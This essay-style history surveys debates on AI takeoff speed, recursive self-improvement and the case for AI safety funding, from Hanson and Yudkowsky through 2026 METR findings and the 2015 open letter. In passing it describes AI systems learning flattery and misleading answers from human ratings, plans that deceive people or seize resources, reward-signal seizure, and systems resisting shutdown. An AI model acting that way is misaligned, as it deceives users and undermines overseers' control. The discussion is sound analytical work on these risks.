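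Hanson thought that most progress comes from large numbers of small innovations, and that a capable machine would need a lot of knowledge more than a brilliant design. He also pointed out that knowledge spreads as staff change jobs and firms copy each other's products, and that a firm that trades with others usually does better than one that makes everything itself. A small, isolated project trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be competing with everything the world knew. Yudkowsky doubted that AI programs of different designs could exchange what they had learned so easily.

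Other economists were more skeptical than Hanson. A blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with him that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if at all, but was surprised by how readily he granted that superintelligence was plausible.

Neither man foresaw the methods that succeeded. Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, but it never came close to general intelligence. Language models needed a vast amount of human knowledge, as he would have expected. But they absorbed it with one general method, without anyone building each skill separately, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

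### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself.

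Suppose the system supplies all the effort, and its optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*. It starts with *I* = 1 at time *t* = 0, and *k* is a constant. The growth of *I* then depends only on the recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance stays constant at *k*, growth is exponential, like compound interest:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I = e^{t/k}$$

If each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance is *k*/*I*, then

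$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k/I} = \frac{I^2}{k}, \qquad I = \frac{k}{k-t}$$

Here every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *I* becomes infinite at time *k*. No real machine could do that, so something missing from the model, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop the growth before then.

If each gain makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance is *kI*, then the system becomes better at research exactly as fast as research becomes more difficult:

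$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{kI} = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad I = 1 + \frac{t}{k}$$

This is a straight line, and every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With *k* set at ten years, the three assumptions give these levels of intelligence:

| Years | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.9 |
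| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 7.4 | none: the formula fails at year 10 | 3 |

The machine improves itself in every column, so Yudkowsky's loop alone does not produce an explosion. His argument also requires recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much, and he offered the comparison with apes as support for this. Hanson's argument implies that no single discovery makes all the later ones easy. Neither had measured how recalcitrance changes in AI research. Measuring it would have been difficult, because the three results are still close together after five years and intelligence has no agreed unit. In a 2014 post, Hanson even doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that a system could have more of.

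### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, avoided the problem of units by measuring takeoff by economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has known, and it could easily be what Bostrom called moderate.

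Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. He predicted that before anyone had an incredibly powerful AI, someone would have a merely very powerful one that was already transforming the economy. In response to the comparison with apes, he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump when selection began to favour it. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, which leaves less room for a jump.

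He did not think this prospect was safe. On his account, AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner, and people might have only a few years of very rapid change to learn how to control it. In a 2019 essay, he described how people could lose control without a sudden takeover, by handing more and more decisions to systems that pursued easily measured targets. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

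World output may rise too late to warn of a takeoff. A company could use its best systems to build better ones before selling any, and regulation could keep AI out of large parts of the economy until it was too strong to control. So far the economy has shown little sign of a takeoff. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that machines now surpass people at most mental tasks, yet the world remains much the same apart from a boom in data centres. If so, this counts against Christiano's expectation that very powerful AI would transform the economy first. But people still direct AI research, so the period he was describing may not have begun.

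### AI in AI research, 2026

AI companies now use AI heavily to build more AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding tool appeared, and that each person produces eight times as much code. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. These figures support Yudkowsky's claim that AI would take part in its own improvement. But code and spending are inputs to research, and neither figure measures how fast the models improve.

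Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined when the loop would sustain itself. Most of the nine authors are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They ask how much the pace of progress rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. If the pace rises by more than 1%, they call this a self-sustaining acceleration, because growth would speed up without any extra staff or chips. If the pace rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate gradually falls. In the worked cases above, the pace rises by 2% when recalcitrance is *k*/*I*, 1% when it is constant and 0% when it is *kI*.

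Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Suppose a model gains one point and this makes research more productive by a fraction ε. From past data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms would eventually become more efficient by about the same proportion, and that the index would rise by 6.5 times that fraction. The loop sustains itself if one point leads to more than one further point:

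$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.15$$

Each point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so one point would lead to roughly 0.6 of another, which would lead to 0.36, and so on until the effect died out.

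That result favours Hanson for now, but it is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar test, in which feedback becomes self-amplifying when it outweighs the growing difficulty of research. This resembles Yudkowsky's reactor. In the paper's model, AI can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without AI passing it.

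Research could also get stuck on the parts that AI cannot do. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a harvesting robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If the remaining research is much harder, recalcitrance rises.

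A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of only about 4% each. This is the kind of progress Hanson described. METR then let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 of computing each, but they contributed little. Most human effort on the contest had gone into ideas that failed.

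Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, described the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. It also reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that outside testing by METR (2026) agreed. METR had ten business days of access and based its preliminary evaluation partly on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment counts against a takeoff within days or weeks, but a speed-up somewhat below a factor of two would still be large.

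Six weeks later METR published a more detailed investigation, based on internal data and interviews at Anthropic, that included models the company had not released. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. This is higher than the September assessment suggested but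 does not clearly contradict it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the report as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and he quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

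Of all the 2026 results, this one gives Yudkowsky the most support, because AI appears to have made AI research considerably faster. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that finding. But a doubling over a year is much slower than a leap within weeks, and people still do the research with AI as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. If those estimates are even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity is lost before it reaches the finished model, much as Hanson would have predicted.

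It is less clear whether Hanson was right that knowledge would spread. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

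## How much the far future should count: Bostrom's arithmetic and Karnofsky's objections

Someone who doubts that a takeoff will happen may still want to prepare for one if enough depends on it. Bostrom made that case in 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence*. He based it on an estimate of how many people might live in the future if nothing goes badly wrong, and it had little to do with computers.

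### A billion years of people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. On those figures, more than 10¹³ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the region. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

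Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although his argument appears to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing compared with never settling them. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument works without space travel or simulated minds. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that a billion people can live on it at any time, and that each lives for a century:

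$$\frac{10^9 \text{ years} \times 10^9 \text{ people}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16} \text{ lives}$$

Now suppose that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected number of lives saved is

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

or 100 million. The action will almost certainly make no difference. But its expected value is a hundred times that of saving a million people for sure.

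Bostrom then repeated the calculation for 10⁵² simulated lives, allowing only a 1% chance that this figure was right. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, ten billion times as many. The error doesn't change his conclusion, but a reader may be uneasy about reasoning with numbers so large that an error of this size makes no difference.

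From these sums Bostrom derived a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not present it as an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims.

The argument counts a life as equally valuable whenever someone lives it, even if that person will exist only because of what people do now. Many philosophers reject this. They think morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. To support his view, Bostrom quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference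 between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of human history.

The argument also adds up the value of lives without limit, so 10¹⁶ similar lives are worth 10¹⁶ times as much as one. Someone who thinks extra lives matter less once there are already a great many would get a smaller total.

Finally, the argument requires someone to estimate a change in risk as small as 10⁻⁸ and be willing to act on it. Bostrom derived the 10¹⁶ from stated assumptions, but the 10⁻⁸ was only an illustration. Nobody knew whether a given donation would reduce the risk, or by how much. If a donation raised the risk by 10⁻⁸, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that theories of this kind had unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

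### Rough estimates and Pascal's mugging

Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge-fund analyst who co-founded GiveWell, had met many donors who argued this way. Some told him that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, given "any imaginable probability of success". His reply, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), applied to all rough estimates, including those for charities that treat children for worms.

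Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

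Charities do not have reviews to count. Karnofsky therefore asked Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out an equivalent. A donor begins with a *prior*, a view of how much good such actions usually do. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0 with variance *P*. The variance measures how widely the values are spread and is the square of the standard deviation. Someone then offers an estimate *e*, and its possible errors also follow a bell curve, with variance *E*. The donor's adjusted estimate should be

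$$e \times \frac{P}{P+E}$$

If *e* is 100 and both variances are 1, the adjusted value is 50. If the estimate is much rougher, with *E* = 10,000, the adjusted value is 100/10,001, so the donor should treat a promise of 100 units of good as worth about 0.01 units.

Karnofsky used this formula to answer a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give to his threat, he can name enough victims to make the expected harm outweigh the loss of five dollars. Anyone who decides by multiplying the probability by the harm has to pay him, and also the next stranger who makes the same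 threat.

Assuming a 99.99% chance that the mugger is lying looks cautious, but it only divides the expected harm by 10,000, and he can add more zeros. Karnofsky supposed instead that the error in a claim of size *X* is about as large as *X* itself. With a prior variance of 1, the adjusted value is then

$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. The more the mugger threatens, the less attention he deserves.

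That result depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats very large values as practically impossible. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are rare but do occur. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks similar near the middle but has far more probability at the extremes. If half of its probability lies between −1 and 1, about one action in 300 is worth more than 100. For an estimate of 100, the two priors give these adjusted values:

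| Standard deviation of the error | Bell-curve prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | about 98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.95 |

A donor with a bell-curve prior would dismiss even a fairly precise measurement of an exceptionally good charity, whereas a donor with the Cauchy prior would believe that measurement and still discount the rough one by 99%. But under the Cauchy prior the mugger no longer weakens his case by exaggerating, because the adjusted value stays near 0.95 however much he claims. If the prior's tails are heavier still, the adjusted value grows with the claim, so the mugger can again succeed by claiming more.

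The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charity group Giving What We Can, raised this issue in the comments. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal prior (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) suited the mugger's case. He wrote that even health programmes did not quite fit one, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky answered that such a prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought and that most of his own argument did not need it. Karnofsky was right that rough estimates generally need discounting, but his solution to the mugging does need a prior without very heavy tails. He also admitted that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework.

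In the same comments, Amodei accepted expected value as a goal but thought that people who tried to calculate it explicitly would usually mislead themselves. He doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that reduced poverty. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* later argued that people should hesitate more when they are unsure of the reasoning that produced a probability, even after they have adjusted the probability for their uncertainty. It rejected the idea that they should then simply choose whatever has the highest expected value.

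The case for working on AI risk is less clearly a mugging. Yudkowsky rejected the argument from tiny probabilities and thought a catastrophe was likely unless people prevented it. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he acknowledged that these figures relied heavily on subjective judgment. The tiny number in his sum is the effect of one small contribution, and it resembles the chance that a single vote decides an election. People can estimate that chance from past elections, but donors who wanted to reduce the risk from AI had no similar record, so Karnofsky's doubts about guesswork still applied.

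### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of them. But he did not consider Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later MIRI, a good place to give money. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder, who supported the institute. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed.

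In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, a machine whose goal fits what people want, before anyone built a superintelligence. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if its makers believed it was Friendly. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that its goal was safe, he put the probability of catastrophe above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes. He quoted the programmer Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts have worked on security proofs for decades and still find some that are wrong or that define security incorrectly.

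Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". A tool works out which action would score highest on some measure and reports the result, whereas an "agent" also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool and that more intelligent software could too. He thought a tool with superhuman abilities could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

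Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen together. Specialised programs might change the world so much before a general AI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Programmers might also never need a separate theory of friendliness. For example, they judged Siri's intelligence by how helpful it was, so they would not have counted a harmful program as intelligent. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

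Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. Its staff believed they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. Few impressive people had endorsed its specific claims, and he doubted that its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, agreed with them. Its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year. He concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would. He thought its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that if it had any effect, it would increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

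Karnofsky's critique did not depend on superintelligence being impossible or very far away. He also called reducing global catastrophic risks a fairly promising cause. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, reviewed a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

### Tools and agents

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is safe because its users know what they want from a route and can see almost everything that matters about it. A superhuman plan for curing a disease or reorganising an economy would have far too many consequences for anyone to check. The program would have to choose which to show, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, which is again the problem of specifying human values. Yudkowsky also denied that tool AI was such an obvious proposal that his institute had been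 negligent to ignore it. He argued that studying such alternatives was part of a safety researcher's job.

Bostrom discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence*, arguing that a program that searches widely enough for solutions may find ones its designers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would generate a regular signal. The search instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A much more powerful search might produce a plan that required taking resources from people or deceiving them, even if no one had set out to build an agent.

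For several years after 2020, language models looked rather like Karnofsky's tools, because they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. This supports his position against the view that a general AI would have to be an agent from the start. But the separation between output and action, which he relied on, also made the models easy to turn into agents. Developers let the model's text trigger actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and fed the results back to it. Such agents now write most of the code at some AI companies.

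Commercial pressure explains much of this change. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, because waiting for a person to approve every step slows the work down. In share trading, for instance, a program that only advises a human loses to one that can trade within milliseconds. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, and that security measures against such people would be more useful. He had also imagined that people would gradually stop reviewing an AI's requests for more data after the reviews had gone well for a while. Users of coding agents do something similar when they stop approving each command.

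Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone has held up less well. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards flattery as well as accuracy, so a system that only answers questions can still learn to mislead.

### Open Philanthropy changes its position

Karnofsky continued to question the institute after it became MIRI. Open Philanthropy (2013) published a record in which he pressed MIRI's leaders on who was doing what. Yudkowsky answered that he needed to write up a list of open problems quickly, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

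Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project to find good uses for money outside the proven charities that GiveWell usually recommended. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In its August 2015 overview of AI risk, GiveWell explained that it was taking up the subject because the stakes were very high and few philanthropists were paying attention. Its staff had also looked for good arguments against preparing for the risk, partly by contacting senior computer scientists, and had found most of what they heard unconvincing. Many critics had attacked the idea of a conscious, angry machine instead of the possibility that a machine would faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

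The overview treated Karnofsky's idea of tool AI as one reason to be unsure whether people would lose control of an agent, no longer as a reason to reject the whole scenario. It also covered dangers that MIRI had largely neglected. Governments could use AI for surveillance and social control, for example, and a country that expected a rival to gain advanced military AI might act rashly, which could weaken nuclear deterrence. Amodei, by then a scientific adviser to the project, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

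GiveWell's reasoning was weaker in its use of an open letter about making AI robust and beneficial, which many prominent researchers had signed that year. GiveWell was unsure whether the signers meant to support work on the loss of control. It counted their support as a reason to take the problem seriously if they did, but if they did not, it took their signatures as a sign that experts were not examining the question carefully, which it also considered a reason for concern.

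In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research competition. In 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk a priority and estimated at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had. That year Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. It also gave $500,000 to MIRI, despite strong reservations about the quality of MIRI's research.

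Karnofsky publicly listed AI risk among the subjects on which he had changed his mind, but he did not adopt Bostrom's arithmetic. A 10% chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and a donor who cared only about the next few decades could have acted on it. Most of the money also went to people other than the institute he had criticised. Still, the 2015 overview concluded that extreme uncertainty, together with plausibility and very large stakes, was a reason to prepare. In 2011 he had warned against letting large stakes make up for weak evidence. The difference was that he now found the danger plausible. He had reached that judgment through reading and conversation, and his formula could not be used to check it.

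### If the danger never ends

More recently, Thorstad has argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who make estimates like the 10¹⁶ lives have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, in part by neglecting how risk accumulates. To last a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row. Even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so requires an average risk of no more than about 1.4 in a million per century.

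Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and that the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of the centuries that follow is

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, humanity lasts five centuries on average. With a billion people living in each, the expected number of future lives is five billion, rather than 10¹⁶. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

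The result is awkward for people who think that existential risk is high. They have more risk to reduce, but each reduction is worth less because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. In this model, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, whatever the value of *r*. Thorstad also considered a version where each century is better than the last by a constant amount. If the risk is 20%, eliminating it for one century is then worth five times the value of the present century, which is still far below Bostrom's figure.

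The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. In 2013 Bostrom had given three reasons to think so: a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation spread over many, a mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help it to foresee threats. If the risk falls almost to zero after this century, humanity can again expect a long future. Even a 1% chance of this restores about 1% of Bostrom's total, which makes the 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk worth a million lives again. To defeat the argument completely, Thorstad's side needs to be very confident that the risk will stay high. But the reply again depends on a small probability of a vast future, and people who shared Karnofsky's worries already distrusted arguments of that kind.

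### Counting only people alive now

Some supporters of AI safety argue for it without counting future generations. In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only existing people matter. On that view, extinction would deprive about six billion people of an average of 40 years of life each. He thought this would make reducing the risk very important but not overwhelmingly so, comparable to fighting poverty or disease.

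There are now about eight billion people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, and reducing it by 10⁻⁸ would save 80. A $10 million research programme that reduced the risk by 10⁻⁸ would therefore cost $125,000 per life saved, far more than the several thousand dollars that GiveWell's best charities need. If it reduced the risk by 10⁻⁶, it would cost $1,250 per life saved, less than those charities need. Counting only people alive today means that the decision no longer depends on the value of future people, but it depends even more on how much the research reduces the risk.

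This view also changes how long people should be willing to wait for advanced technology. Bostrom noted that existing people might gain enormously longer lives from it, but only if it arrived before they died. Someone who counted only existing people would therefore have to balance safety against speed. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about sixteen months, instead of ten million years.

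## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the money

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that few impressive people had endorsed the Singularity Institute's claims. By the end of January 2015 the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory had signed the same open letter as Yudkowsky, and Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research. Apart from those in Bostrom's book, the arguments had barely changed since 2012, but more famous people were now making them, and the letter put the case in words that sceptics could accept.

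### Hawking and Musk

In May 2014 The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, the best known of the four. They began with *Transcendence*, a new film about a superhuman machine, and warned readers not to dismiss the idea of such machines as science fiction. They expected autonomous weapons first and economic upheaval later, and then discussed I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether it can be controlled at all.

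The four writers argued that people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on AI's risks. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that superintelligence is coming, because the aliens have announced their arrival. The writers were not neutral about the institutes, since Tegmark ran one and Hawking advised another.

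Musk used stronger language. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he likened AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

### The meeting in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided the money and organisational support. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing another person's remarks without permission. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Slides online from "The Future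 of AI"*, adds that they did not announce the meeting until it was over. Researchers who had avoided the subject to protect their reputations could therefore discuss it in private.

The programme also made attendance easy to justify. Its four sessions covered AI's economic impact, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Only one, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence. Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky was on its panel. Robin Hanson was on the panel about jobs. The scientific organisers included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and the two researchers who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09.

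Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who attended the conference, recalled in a discussion published by the Carnegie Council (2018) that AI researchers did not know the people outside their field who had thought about its ethics for years. He said that specialists in machine ethics and engineering ethics, investigators of major accidents, and test pilots were among those who were absent or had no real voice.

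### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The institute released its open letter a week later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 initial signatories, and Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now gives a total of 11,251. The letter is a few paragraphs long and calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

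Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, as did LeCun and Vincent Müller, who both later criticised arguments like Bostrom's. A sceptic could sign because the letter's request is as reasonable for a self-driving car as for a superintelligence.

The details were in an accompanying document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), under the same title, later published as an article. Its short-term part covers economics, law and computer science. It asks which jobs machines will take first and how to support the people who lose them, who should be liable when a driverless car crashes, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, and what happens to privacy when software can interpret surveillance footage. The long-term part is almost entirely about computer science. Both parts use the same four technical headings:

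| Heading | Short-term research | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proofs about learning systems, such as those in cars, whose designers know their surroundings only partly | Proofs about systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves |
| Validity: are those the right requirements? | Requirements without unwanted side effects | Systems that learn human values, and do not seize control of their own reward signal |
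| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Defences against hackers | "Containers" for an AI that might itself be dangerous |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Handing control between a car and its driver | "Corrigible" systems, which do not resist changes or shutdown |

The heading "validity" best shows how the two parts fit together. A proof about a program has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the program can behave badly because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and pick up the same dirt again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor, but they could not have proved that their requirement was the right one, because "desirable" has no formal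 definition. Bostrom's machine that paralyses people's faces into grins fails in the same way. A household-robot engineer could work on this problem without believing anything about superintelligence.

Other long-term topics are harder to separate from Bostrom's concerns. An AI that rewrites itself would need to check that its new version reasons correctly. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle, because a consistent formal system strong enough for the job cannot prove its own consistency, or that of an equally powerful successor. The software of 2015 did not require a solution to this problem. The document discusses an intelligence explosion by name only at the end, alongside the AAAI panel's stated doubts.

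Russell and colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" probability of someone building human-level AI was enough to justify research on it, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a good reason to distrust experts who are certain that something will never happen. But experts have also predicted advances that didn't come, as the early AI researchers did. The comparison with insurance is also limited, because insurers know how often houses burn down and pay out when one does, while nobody knew how likely human-level AI was or whether this research would make it safer.

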